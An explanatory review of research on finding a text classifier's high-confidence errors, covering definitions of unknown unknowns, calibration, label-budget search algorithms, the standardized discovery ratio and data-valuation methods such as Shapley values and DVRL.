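# Finding a text classifier's confident errors by attacking its most valuable training samples

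## Confident errors, unknown unknowns and blind spots

A text classifier assigns each piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, or hate speech or harmless. Organisations use classifiers where there is too much text for people to read. Most classifiers output a confidence score, which helps staff decide which labels to check by hand. A high score on a wrong label gives them no warning of the error. Researchers have been looking for such confident errors since at least 2011. One recent proposal is to take the training examples that contribute most to a classifier's performance, reword them slightly without changing their meaning, and record where the classifier becomes confidently wrong. Chen (2024) tested this proposal in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Blind Spot Illumination in LLMs through Data Valuation and Synthetic Sample Generation*,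 and got mixed results.

Most recent classifiers in this field start from a pretrained language model such as Google's BERT (2018). Developers fine-tune the model by running labelled examples of the task through it and adjusting its internal weights until the outputs match the labels. These examples are the training set. Developers use a separate validation set to make choices during training, such as when to stop, and a test set, which plays no part in training, to measure how well the model works on new text. Chen used 25,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) for training, 500 for validation and 25,000 for testing.

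In a task with two labels, the fine-tuned model outputs two probabilities that sum to 1, say 0.93 for "positive" and 0.07 for "negative". It predicts the label with the larger probability, and that probability is its confidence, which therefore cannot fall below 0.5. Galici, Käser and colleagues (2023) instead measure confidence as the distance from 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 0.5, in *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, a study of programs that predict which students will fail a course. Both measures use only the model's own output, so predictions made with a probability of 0.93 are not guaranteed to be right 93% of the time.

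### What counts as a confident error

Write y for the true label of a text, ŷ for the predicted label and c for the confidence. A prediction is an unknown unknown when

ŷ ≠ y and c ≥ τ,

where τ, the confidence threshold, is a number that the investigator chooses. An error with c below τ is a known unknown. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, a workshop paper of 2011, took the two names from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. The low score on a known unknown marks it as doubtful, and staff can send it to a person. An unknown unknown carries no such mark. Some authors use the phrase for any test input unlike the training data, which is a different idea and does not require an error at all.

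Suppose a classifier labels the film review "I have rarely been so grateful for closing credits" positive with 0.94 confidence. The reviewer hated the film, so this error is an unknown unknown at any confidence threshold up to 0.94. The classifier also labels "Less dreadful than the trailer promised, and I would go again" negative, with 0.54 confidence. This error is a known unknown, because someone checking every prediction below 0.65 would catch it.

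Miscalibration is a property of many predictions together. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its predictions at 0.8 confidence are right, and about 90% at 0.9. Suppose it labels a hundred short reviews like "Worth the ticket, I suppose" as positive at 0.9, but only 70 of them are positive. It is then overconfident on such reviews by 20 percentage points. The usual measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error, sorts n predictions into bins B₁, B₂, … by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size: Σ (|Bᵢ|/n) · |acc(Bᵢ) − conf(Bᵢ)|. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can have unknown unknowns. About 20 of every hundred predictions it makes at 0.8 are wrong, and with τ at 0.65 all of those errors count as unknown unknowns.

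An out-of-distribution input is a text unlike the training data. The phone message "ur parcel is waiting, pay 1.99 now" is out of distribution for a filter that learned from emails, even if the filter correctly outputs "spam". An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered to change the prediction. Chen gives the sentence "This film has a special place in my heart", which a classifier labels positive with 80% confidence. After letters are swapped inside three of the words, the classifier labels it negative with 70% confidence. The altered sentence is an unknown unknown at τ = 0.65 but not at τ = 0.9. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) adds a third condition for altered texts, that the change must not affect the true label. Without this condition, a classifier that correctly changed its prediction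 because the meaning had changed would be counted as wrong.

### Where confident errors come from

The standard illustration, from *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), is a hypothetical image classifier whose training photographs contain only black dogs, and only white or brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so the classifier can learn to rely on colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Text collections have similar gaps. Attenberg and colleagues, who worked with a firm's filter for hate speech on web pages, point out that designers can easily overlook some kinds of hate speech (their real example is hatred of dwarves) because they are rare.

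A gap can also appear after training, when the text a classifier receives drifts away from its training text or the task changes slightly. Chen trained a spam classifier on emails and tested it on phone messages. Its accuracy was 37.1%, and its mean confidence was 95.5%. Unfamiliar text may not fully explain the errors. About half the emails were spam, while the phone messages were unevenly split between spam and non-spam, and Chen suspects that this imbalance caused the peak of errors at nearly full confidence.

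More data would not fix every confident error. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, list as one cause a classifier too simple to express the right rule. Galici and colleagues give an invented example of a missing variable, in which most past students already knew some mathematics, so spending little time on the course videos was associated with passing. The classifier then confidently predicts success for a struggling student who also skips the videos, and nobody intervenes. The inputs did not include prior knowledge, and more records of video-watching would not supply it.

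A blind spot is a region of similar inputs in which unknown unknowns cluster. Each text can be pictured as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A decision boundary divides the space between the labels, and the classifier's confidence grows with distance from the boundary. Chen describes two kinds of blind spot. One lies inside the region of another class, as when hostile reviews that use the vocabulary of praise sit deep among the favourable ones. The other lies where there are no training data, as with phone messages given to an email filter. No training example has fixed the boundary there, so a text can receive a high confidence score simply because it is far from a boundary fitted to other texts.

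Chen's formal account of these causes assumes that texts with a given label have the same distribution in training as in use, which is clearly false in the email experiment. Under that assumption, only the proportions of the labels could change, and new text would land in a region with no training data only when the training sample had happened to miss that region.

Finding one error helps in finding the next only if real errors cluster, which has to be tested empirically. Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers to submit web pages that would fool two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, with higher pay for more confident errors. They then trained a new model on only the submitted errors, to distinguish offensive pages that had been classified as harmless from harmless pages that had been classified as offensive. The model did well on held-out submitted errors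 but badly on errors found by ordinary sampling, so the workers' errors had a pattern that the sampled errors didn't share. Some of that pattern may come from the workers themselves, since anyone who found one kind of page that paid well had reason to submit more like it.

Lakkaraju and colleagues measured clustering without that complication. They grouped confident predictions with similar features and similar confidence, then computed the entropy of the errors across the groups, −Σ sₚ log₂ sₚ, where sₚ is group p's share of all the unknown unknowns. The entropy is 0 when all the errors are in one group and highest when they are spread evenly. On all four of their datasets, it was 32–37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. For example, an even spread over eight groups has an entropy of 3 bits, and reducing that by 35% gives 1.95 bits, close to the 2 bits of an even spread over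 four groups.

That is a real concentration, but in three of the four datasets the researchers had created the blind spot themselves by deleting whole subgroups from the training data, so clustering was almost guaranteed. The fourth dataset is better evidence because they deleted nothing from it. There, the classifier learned from Amazon reviews of electronics and then labelled reviews of books. The published figures are for decision trees, which on text used the words present and ignored their order. The evidence is weaker for fine-tuned language models. In a preliminary study, Lippmann and colleagues planted blind spots by hand and showed that their remedy reached them. They say the evidence from their main experiments is indirect, since nobody knows where the real blind spots are.

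### How much the threshold decides

The value of 0.65 for τ is a convention. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose it without giving a reason, as Chen notes when adopting it. Chen also cites Bansal and Weld for the value, but their paper never gives τ a number.

The confidence threshold of 0.65 is also low. A calibrated classifier is wrong 35% of the time at that confidence, so users should expect some errors there. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) lists a realistic confidence score among the assumptions behind searches for unknown unknowns. If that assumption holds, errors just above 0.65 need no special explanation. Attenberg and colleagues avoided this problem by using a reward that increased with the confidence of the error, without a sharp cut-off.

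Ten invented predictions show what the threshold does. The last column moves every confidence halfway towards 0.5.

| Prediction | Label | Confidence | Confidence after halving the distance to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 3 | right | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 4 | right | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 5 | right | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 7 | right | 0.74 | 0.62 |
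| 8 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 9 | right | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Four predictions are wrong. Three of them are unknown unknowns at τ = 0.65, and one is at τ = 0.9. Halving the distances reduces the count from three to one at 0.65 and from one to zero at 0.9, but the same four predictions are still wrong. For the count at 0.65, halving the distances has the same effect as keeping the original scores and raising τ to 0.80. The change has some value to a user because it lowers mean confidence from 0.80 to 0.65, closer to the true accuracy of 0.60. But a researcher who reported only the count at 0.65 would appear to have removed two thirds of the confident errors.

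Both effects appear in Chen's results. After an automatic attack on the IMDb test reviews, the baseline classifier mislabelled 17,385 of them. Of those errors, 10,024 (58%) were unknown unknowns at τ = 0.65, compared with 3,503 (20%) at τ = 0.9. The ranking of methods also changed. Of the six training variants Chen compared on these reviews, the one with the fewest unknown unknowns at 0.65 did not have the fewest at 0.9.

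Results on the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, show the effect of overall confidence. One variant, which gave training samples unequal weight, cut the number of unknown unknowns from 387 to 337, but its accuracy on unaltered text also fell from 81.0% to 69.9%, and its mean confidence from 83.3% to 75.4%. Chen attributes the lower count to the loss of confidence rather than to any repair of blind spots, which is surely right. A count of unknown unknowns therefore means little without the classifier's accuracy and mean confidence.

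### Why checking doubtful cases does not find them

When the labelling budget is limited, people usually check the texts with the lowest confidence first. In the table above, a budget of two checks would cover predictions 10 and 9 and find one known unknown. The error at 0.96 would be checked ninth. Attenberg and colleagues object that such methods search where unknown unknowns cannot be. This follows from the definition, which excludes every text with confidence below τ.

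Random checking can find errors at any confidence level, but it can be very slow. Attenberg and colleagues give the example of a filter that is right 95% of the time on each class, on a web where one page in a thousand contains hate speech. A random sample of 20,000 pages would contain about 20 hateful ones, and the filter would miss about one of them. Finding that page would mean reading all 20,000, including about 1,000 that the filter had wrongly flagged as hateful. In their experiment on hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 9% of the pages in a sample spread evenly over its range of scores, compared with 27% of the pages that the paid workers submitted. A quarter of the errors that the workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had scored as harmless with 100% confidence.

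The objection does not apply to confidence ranking itself. When a search is restricted to predictions above τ, it is reasonable to start with the least confident. Bansal and Weld found that this order beat the more elaborate search algorithm of Lakkaraju and colleagues on a measure that rewards variety among the errors.

### Newer classifiers

These numbers come from models that are old by 2026 standards. Bansal and Weld used logistic regression for text, Chen used BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT, and Lippmann and colleagues used BERT and the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Lippmann and colleagues argue that small models are more prone to confident errors than large ones. If so, current systems should make fewer of these errors, but tests on BERT and Llama 2 cannot show how many fewer.

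Confidence is harder to define when a large language model is used as a classifier without fine-tuning. It has to come either from the probability that the model assigns to the words of the label or from a figure that the model writes on request. The two can differ for the same text, so a prediction may be an unknown unknown by one measure and a known unknown by the other. For a threshold of 0.65, or any other, to be meaningful, anyone counting confident errors in a classifier from 2025 or 2026 would have to state which score they used and how well it was calibrated.

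## Searching for confident errors with a limited labelling budget

Recognising an unknown unknown requires the true label, which for new text usually means paying someone to read it. Researchers call the source of true labels an oracle. If a firm's classifier has confidence above τ on 100,000 unlabelled reviews and the firm can afford only 500 true labels, it has to choose which 500 reviews to send to the oracle. Training samples are attractive targets for attacks partly because they already have labels. If rewording a training review preserves its meaning, the original label still holds, so the search uses computing time instead of a reader's time.

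The earlier methods don't need the classifier's training data, only new inputs and the classifier's output for each one. They therefore suit a firm that rents a classifier over the internet and never sees how the supplier built it.

### Paying people to fool the classifier

Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to search for the errors. The workers earned one cent for every five web pages they submitted, and up to 50 cents more for each page that fooled the classifier. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, decided the true labels.

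The scheme took several attempts to get right. At first, workers waited minutes or hours to hear whether a page had succeeded, so the researchers let them see the classifier's output immediately. The researchers wanted hateful pages that the classifier had missed, but workers then sent in harmless pages it had flagged as hateful, because these were easier to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong about them. In response, the researchers set a separate task for each kind of error, and then tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence.

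The advantage over ordinary sampling was smaller for adult content than for hate speech. Just over 25% of the submitted pages were errors, compared with 16% of a sample spread evenly over the classifier's scores. These rates leave out the pages that workers tried and dropped after seeing that the classifier got them right. They show that the method saves the trusted judges' time, but they don't measure the total human effort.

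### Sorting the inputs and sampling the promising groups

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the search to an algorithm and kept people only as the oracle. The investigator first chooses a critical class, meaning a label that is costly when it is wrong. For film reviews, the researchers chose "positive". The search then covers every text that the classifier labelled positive with confidence above τ, and the budget B is the number of true labels the investigator can buy. Each purchase has a utility of

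u(x) = 1[ŷ ≠ y] − γ · cost(x),

where the first term is 1 if the text turns out to be an unknown unknown and 0 if it does not. The cost of reading a text runs from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, and γ, which the researchers set at 0.2, fixes how much that cost matters. An error in the longest review is therefore worth 0.8 and an error in the shortest is worth 1, while a correct prediction on the longest review loses 0.2. The aim is to choose the B texts with the highest total utility.

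The algorithm begins by sorting the texts into groups. A standard data-mining program supplies candidate descriptions, such as "contains *battery* but not *refund*". A description gets a low penalty if it is short and if the texts that fit it resemble each other in wording and confidence but differ from the rest. Finding the best set of descriptions to cover every text is intractable for large collections, so the algorithm adds one description at a time, choosing the one that covers the most ungrouped texts relative to its penalty.

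Deciding which group to draw from is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm first draws one text from each group and has it labelled. It then always draws from the group with the highest ū + b, where ū is the group's average utility and b is a bonus that is larger for groups with few draws. Groups that have produced errors get more draws, and the bonus ensures that rarely drawn groups still get an occasional one. Labelled texts do not go back into their group, so a group with many errors can run out of them. To allow for this, the algorithm gives less weight to old results as a group shrinks. A result from when 20 texts were left counts half as much once only 10 are left.

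In the image experiment, for example, one group consisted of white chihuahuas, another of white cats and another of brown dogs. The training photographs had included white cats but no white or brown dogs. The algorithm requested few labels for the cats and many for the dogs, until no chihuahuas were left.

The method depends on features that separate a blind spot from other inputs. If a classifier fails on sarcasm and the method groups reviews only by the words they contain, sarcastic reviews may end up in every group. Lakkaraju and colleagues accept that without informative features, no algorithm would do better than blind search.

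They tested the method on two sets of 10,000 sentences about films (one labelled positive or negative, the other subjective or objective), on the Amazon reviews, and on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. The budget was a generous 20% of the confident predictions. They measured regret, the shortfall in total utility compared with a search that always draws from the best group. When every algorithm drew from the same groups, their method had the lowest regret on both sets of film sentences and on the photographs. An existing bandit algorithm did slightly better on the Amazon reviews, the only dataset without a planted blind spot.

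The full method, including the grouping, had lower regret on all four datasets than choosing inputs at random or checking the least confident predictions first. It also beat two methods that picked the inputs least like the training data, even though it did not use that data itself.

### Finding the same blind spot again

Bansal and Weld objected that this utility function gives the fiftieth example of one blind spot the same value as the first example of another. It also doesn't account for how well the errors show the extent of a blind spot, or how common such inputs are. A bandit algorithm makes the repetition worse because it keeps returning to the group that has scored highest so far. Bansal and Weld inspected the first five errors that an optimal bandit policy found among the cat and dog photographs, and most were similar tabby cats near a cage.

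They proposed valuing a set of errors by how much of the collection lies close to it. If S is the set of unknown unknowns found so far, its utility is

U = Σₓ cₓ · max_{q∈S} sim(x, q),

where the sum runs over all the texts in the search, cₓ is the confidence of the prediction on x, and sim is a similarity that falls from 1 for identical texts towards 0 for very different ones. The reasoning is that a known error tells a user what to expect from similar inputs.

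Suppose the search covers five reviews, all with confidence 0.8. Three are sarcastic and two are about foreign films. Similarity is 0.9 between reviews of the same kind and 0.1 between kinds. Finding one error on a sarcastic review is worth 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2.40. A second sarcastic error would then add only 0.08, while an error on a foreign-film review would add 1.36. Apart from the effort of reading each review, Lakkaraju and colleagues' function would give the two additions the same value.

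Mathematicians call these diminishing returns submodularity, which means that adding an error to a set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set contained in it. It holds here because a new error adds value only for texts that are closer to it than to any earlier error, and each earlier error can only reduce the number of such texts. Choosing the best B errors is intractable even for someone who knows where all the errors are. But because the utility is submodular and never falls when errors are added, that person could pick the error with the largest gain at each step and be guaranteed a utility within a constant factor of the best possible.

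A real search does not know where the errors are. Bansal and Weld's algorithm therefore multiplies each possible gain by an estimate of the probability that the classifier is wrong on that text. The estimate starts from the classifier's confidence, and changes as labels come in from the same cluster of texts:

new estimate = (λ · starting estimate + errors found) / (λ + labels bought).

If the starting estimate is 0.2 and λ is 5, finding three errors in five labels raises the estimate to 0.4. The guarantee no longer applies, because any label may show that the prediction was correct, in which case it adds no value.

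Bansal and Weld compared their search with the bandit search and with a greedy search that knew every error in advance.

| Dataset | Gain in coverage utility over the bandit search | Share of the all-knowing search's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, subjective or objective | 24% | 63% |
| Film sentences, positive or negative | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Photographs of cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

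The gains over the bandit search are unsurprising because, as Bansal and Weld acknowledge, its designers were maximising something else. Checking the least confident predictions first is a stronger baseline. Bansal and Weld report beating it on all four datasets. In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Karsten Maurer and Walter Bennette repeated the comparison on 1,000 random samples from each of the same datasets, with 100 labels per search, and found the reverse. They explain that the coverage utility rewards errors near confident predictions, even when the errors themselves are not confident. Checking the least confident predictions finds more errors, and many mild errors can score higher than a few serious ones. This is a real weakness in the measure, although the two sets of results remain in conflict.

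Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, made more use of crowd workers. They trained a classifier on photographs of three kinds of object and tested it on six. For each photograph the classifier labelled confidently, they made two lists of the most similar photographs, one based on the classifier's features and the other on captions that people had written. They treated the prediction as suspect if the lists had little overlap. They added the 100 most suspect photographs to the training set, with labels taken from the captions, then retrained the classifier and repeated the process. Accuracy rose from 46% to 82% by the tenth round.

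For the same number of selected photographs, this method found more unknown unknowns than the bandit and coverage searches, although coverage search produced the better retrained classifier up to about 500 photographs. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage because five people had captioned every photograph in the test set, whereas the other searches needed a label only for each photograph they selected.

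### Errors that the confidence score already predicts

Suppose a search buys 100 labels for predictions that a calibrated classifier made with 0.9 confidence. If it finds 10 errors, the investigator has learned only that the score was accurate. To show a blind spot, the search has to find more. Maurer and Bennette therefore divide the number of errors found by the number expected:

standardized discovery ratio = errors found / Σ (1 − c),

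where the sum runs over every text that the oracle labelled. They adapted the ratio from epidemiology, where researchers compare the deaths in a group of patients with the number that the patients' initial risks would predict. A ratio of 1 means that errors turned up at the expected rate. Fifty labels at 0.70 confidence should reveal 15 errors, so finding 15 gives a ratio of 1. Fifty labels at 0.96 should reveal two, so finding six gives a ratio of 3. The search at 0.96 found fewer errors but much better evidence of a blind spot.

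The ratio can expose a blind spot in a classifier that is calibrated overall. Suppose it labels 1,000 reviews with 0.9 confidence and gets 100 wrong, as that confidence implies, but those 100 are all the sarcastic ones. A search that checks 50 sarcastic reviews finds 50 errors where 0.9 confidence implies five, a ratio of 10. If a classifier is overconfident everywhere, any search gets a high ratio, even a random one, so a search's ratio should be compared with that of a random search on the same classifier.

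Maurer and Bennette designed their own search to target overconfidence. It rewards each error by log(1/(1 − c)), where c is the classifier's confidence, and subtracts the average distance from each input to the nearest error found. The reward is 2.3 at 0.9 confidence and 4.6 at 0.99. On the film sentences, where the classifiers were most overconfident at confidences just above 0.65, the bandit, coverage and least-confident-first searches had ratios similar to that of the new search. On the Amazon reviews and the photographs, where the overconfidence occurred at higher confidence, the new search usually had the highest ratio. Its median ratio on the photographs was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the other two.

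Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, ran a harder test on three collections of photographs. They first calibrated each classifier on validation data, so that any excess of errors would not simply reflect badly scaled scores. Each search then obtained labels for 50 of 2,000 confident predictions, and they repeated this 1,000 times. On two of the collections, the bandit, coverage, least-confident-first and random searches all had ratios near 1. On the third, where a classifier trained on colour photographs of faces had to label grey ones, all four ratios were close to 2. Since random search did about as well as the rest, the excess errors there must have come mostly from general overconfidence. Only a new search, which looked for images where an unusually small alteration flipped the prediction, did clearly better on all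 three collections.

All the searches also spread their labels about equally widely, so the repetition that worried Bansal and Weld did not appear. These were image classifiers, and text classifiers might behave differently. The result still counts against the earlier algorithms, because most of their advantage over random search disappeared once the comparison accounted for confidence. Bennette and colleagues caution that a ratio above 1 on their measure suggests overconfidence but does not prove it when an algorithm has chosen the texts, because their proof requires a random sample.

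### Searches for failures in newer systems

More recent research on the budget problem includes work on language models that looks for failures of any kind, not only confident errors. *ProbeLLM* (2026) splits a fixed budget of test questions between new topics and closer exploration of particular areas. It then groups the wrong answers into recurring failure modes, which partly addresses Bansal and Weld's complaint about counting near-duplicates.

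*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) reports that, with a budget of 50 tests, searches that learn from earlier results achieved 66–86% of the score of an ideal search, compared with about 24% for uniform or random testing. The choice of algorithm mattered less as the budget approached the size of the collection. The paper warns that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied or more serious ones, and calls for replication on other benchmarks.

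A language model can also replace some of the human labelling. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes how to estimate the probability of failures that testers have not yet seen (its "unknown unknowns"). A cheap labeller, such as a language model, flags failures, and people audit some of the cases to correct the estimate for the labeller's mistakes. Every true failure must have some chance of being audited. The cheap labels reduce manual review, but testing must continue longer before the estimate is reliable enough to stop.

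### Three yardsticks for a search

Three measures from these studies also apply to attacks on training samples. Yield per label is the share of labels obtained that reveal an unknown unknown. Coverage is how much of the collection lies near the errors found. Excess over expected errors is the standardized discovery ratio. Different searches can score best on different measures, as in this invented example, where each search uses 50 labels and the number of kinds of error found stands in for coverage.

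| Search | Errors found | Yield per label | Kinds of error | Errors expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident first | 16 | 32% | 3 | 16 | 1.0 |
| Concentrated on one group | 15 | 30% | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Spread over the collection | 10 | 20% | 6 | 5 | 2.0 |

Checking the least confident predictions finds the most errors, but only as many as expected from the confidence scores. The concentrated search provides the strongest evidence of a blind spot, but it identifies only one. The search that finds the fewest errors would be the most useful for deciding which kinds of text to keep away from the classifier.

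## What it means for a training sample to have high value

Attacking training samples saves the cost of buying labels, but each attack takes computing time, and a training set can contain tens of thousands of texts. When there isn't time to attack them all, value-based selection starts with the samples that have the highest data value. Data value is an estimate of how much a sample contributes to a model's performance on a chosen validation set.

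Researchers developed data values for other purposes, such as finding mislabelled samples and paying people for their data. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) describe a market they were building with a large American hospital. Analysts would pay to train models on medical records, and the patients who supplied the records would share the payment.

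Let D be the whole training set, and let U(S) be the validation accuracy of a model trained on a set S of samples.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest method compares a model trained on all the samples with one trained without sample i:

vᵢ = U(D) − U(D without i).

If accuracy is 92.2% with a certain film review in the training set and 92.0% without it, the review's value is 0.2 percentage points. This comparison, called leave-one-out, dates from work on linear regression in 1977.

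Valuing Chen's 25,000 film reviews this way would take 25,001 rounds of fine-tuning, and most of the values would probably be zero. With 500 validation reviews, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.2 percentage points, and random choices during training can also change it. Chen doubts that anyone could measure the effect of a single sample on a language model.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) encountered the same problem with photographs in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*. They planted corrupted images in a training set to make the model mislabel a particular test image, then trained models on random subsets of the data. Dropping up to half of the images made no difference to the score the model gave the wrong label, so leaving out a single image would have shown almost nothing about its effect.

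Leave-one-out also fails when samples repeat each other, as Yoon, Arık and Pfister point out in *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Suppose a training set contains two copies of its only sarcastic review. Each copy gets a value of zero because removing it changes nothing while the other remains, even though removing both would leave the model with no example of sarcasm.

### The Shapley value

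The Shapley value handles repetition better because it also counts what a sample adds to smaller training sets. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. Here the players are training samples and the winnings are accuracy. For N samples, the value of sample i is

sᵢ = Σ_S [U(S with i) − U(S)] / (N · C(N−1, |S|)),

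where the sum runs over every set S of the other samples, |S| is the number of samples in S, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The divisor turns the sum into an average in which every size of set has equal weight. The same number results from adding the samples one at a time in a random order, noting how much accuracy changes when sample i arrives, and averaging over all possible orders.

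With two samples, A and B, the calculation needs only four accuracies (invented here).

| Training samples | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| A only | 70% |
| B only | 65% |
| Both | 75% |

Adding A first raises accuracy by 20 points and adding it second raises accuracy by 10, so its Shapley value is the average, 15. B raises accuracy by 15 or 5 points, so its value is 10. The two values add up to the whole gain of 25 points. Leave-one-out would give A only 10 and B only 5, because it measures each sample's contribution when the other is already there. If A and B were copies, and accuracy were 70% with either or both, each would have a leave-one-out value of 0 and a Shapley value of 10.

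Jia and colleagues favour the Shapley value because it is the only division with all of the following properties. The values add up to the total gain. Two samples that always contribute the same amount have the same value, and a sample that never contributes anything has a value of zero. If two performance measures are added together, each sample's value under the combined measure is the sum of its values under the two.

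Computing a sample's value exactly is infeasible for all but tiny training sets. Each accuracy measurement normally requires training a model on a different subset of the samples, and N samples have 2ᴺ subsets. Twenty samples would require over a million models. For 25,000 samples, the number of models has more than 7,500 digits.

Researchers therefore estimate Shapley values from randomly chosen orders or sets. Standard sampling requires training on the order of N² log N models, or about 6 billion for 25,000 samples if constant factors are ignored. Jia and colleagues reduced this to N(log N)², or about 2.6 million, which is still far too many for a language model. Lin and colleagues train models on random subsets, then fit a regression that predicts each model's behaviour from which samples it was trained on. If only k samples have a noticeable effect, the number of models needed grows with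 k log N. This saves many models when k is small, as it may be when a few corrupted images cause one error, but it is less clear that only a few film reviews affect overall accuracy.

### Data valuation by reinforcement learning

Yoon and colleagues' method, data valuation using reinforcement learning (DVRL), avoids retraining the model for each sample or set. It trains two models together, a predictor and a value estimator. The predictor performs the task, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. The value estimator takes a training sample with its label and outputs a number w between 0 and 1. During training, w is the probability of using that sample to train the predictor. Afterwards, w is the sample's data value.

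Each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of training samples (2,000 in the original experiments) and compute w for each.
2. Decide at random whether to use each sample, with probability w.
3. Train the predictor on the chosen samples for a fixed number of small updates (200 in the original experiments).
4. Measure the predictor's loss L on the validation set. For a classifier, the loss is larger when the predictor gives the right label a lower probability.
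5. Compare L with δ, a moving average of recent losses. If L is below δ, adjust the estimator to make the same choices more likely, and if L is above δ, make them less likely.

The fifth step cannot use ordinary gradient descent, because a sample is either in or out and there is no slope between the two. Yoon and colleagues use an older algorithm called REINFORCE, which works with the probability of the choices instead. Let sᵢ be 1 if the predictor trained on sample i and 0 if it did not. The probability π of the whole set of choices is the product of wᵢ for every sample used and 1 − wᵢ for every sample left out. The estimator's internal weights φ then change as follows:

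φ ← φ − β (L − δ) ∇ log π,

∇ log π = Σᵢ [sᵢ ∇ log wᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) ∇ log(1 − wᵢ)],

where β sets the size of the step and ∇ is the gradient with respect to φ.

Suppose recent losses average 0.40 and the latest loss is 0.35. L − δ is then −0.05, and the update tends to raise w for the samples the predictor used and lower it for the rest. This one result is used to update all 2,000 choices, so w also tends to rise for a useless sample that happened to be in a good selection. Separating the useful samples from the lucky ones therefore takes many iterations.

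DVRL takes much less computing time than estimating Shapley values. Yoon and colleagues valued 50,000 images in under 12 hours on one graphics processor, including the predictor's initial training. Estimating Shapley values for a simpler set of images, with a much smaller network, took more than a week. A DVRL value of 0.8 means only that the estimator would use the sample four times out of five. Unlike Shapley values, DVRL values are not shares of accuracy and do not add up to a meaningful total.

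### Influence functions

Influence functions usually concern a single prediction. They estimate, without retraining the model, how that prediction would change if one training sample had counted slightly more or less. For the hostile review about closing credits that a classifier labelled positive with 0.94 confidence, an influence function could identify the training reviews that pushed the prediction most strongly towards "positive".

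Influence functions can estimate how much a training sample affects a single prediction. This helps to explain an error that someone has already found, but value-based selection needs a ranking before any errors are known. Ranking samples by their effect on one prediction can also give a very different order from ranking them by value, since a training review may be decisive for one strange prediction and have no measurable effect on accuracy over 500 predictions. Researchers can also use influence functions to estimate a sample's effect on the whole validation set. The result approximates leave-one-out and, as Yoon and colleagues note, has the same main weaknesses.

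### Does the model rely on its high-value samples?

A model trained on 25,000 reviews may not rely on any single one of them, so valuing each review by the effect of removing it could produce a list of zeros. Lin and colleagues could drop half of their training images without effect. The Shapley value avoids this problem because it is also based on what a sample adds to smaller sets, and half of its weight falls on sets with fewer than half of the samples. A review can therefore have a high Shapley value because it would help a model with few other reviews to learn from, even if the finished model would be the same without it.

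The differences between samples can also be small. Jia and colleagues prove that if changing one sample hardly changes the trained model, giving every sample the same value is a good approximation to the Shapley value. For 1,000 images of handwritten digits, they describe most values as close to the average and only a few as significant. Yet the 367 highest-valued images made up half of the total value, compared with 500 if all the values had been equal, so no small group of images held most of the value.

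A sample's value also depends on the other samples. Suppose twenty nearly identical sarcastic reviews together add 4 points of accuracy, and any one of them would add the same 4 points alone. Each has a Shapley value of 0.2 points, less than an unrelated review that adds 1 point by itself. Removing all twenty would lower accuracy four times as much as removing the unrelated review, but a search that attacked the highest-value samples first would attack the unrelated review before any of the twenty.

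DVRL could undervalue the group for a similar reason. If all twenty reviews were in the batch and each had a selection probability of only 0.2, the predictor would still train on at least one of them 99% of the time. Raising their values would barely reduce the loss, so training the estimator would do little to raise them.

A sample's value also depends on the performance measure. Schoch, Xu and Ji (2022) object in *CS-SHAPLEY* that overall accuracy assigns value to samples that make the model worse on their own class. Suppose a model classifies 80% of the validation reviews correctly, with negative and positive reviews each contributing 40 percentage points. Adding one negative review to the training set changes these contributions to 42 and 40, while adding a different negative review changes them to 39 and 43. Both raise accuracy to 82%, but the second makes the model worse at recognising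 negative reviews. *CS-SHAPLEY* replaces accuracy with a · eᵇ, where a is the contribution from the sample's own class and b is the contribution from the others, both written as fractions. On that measure, the first review adds 0.030 and the second adds 0.003.

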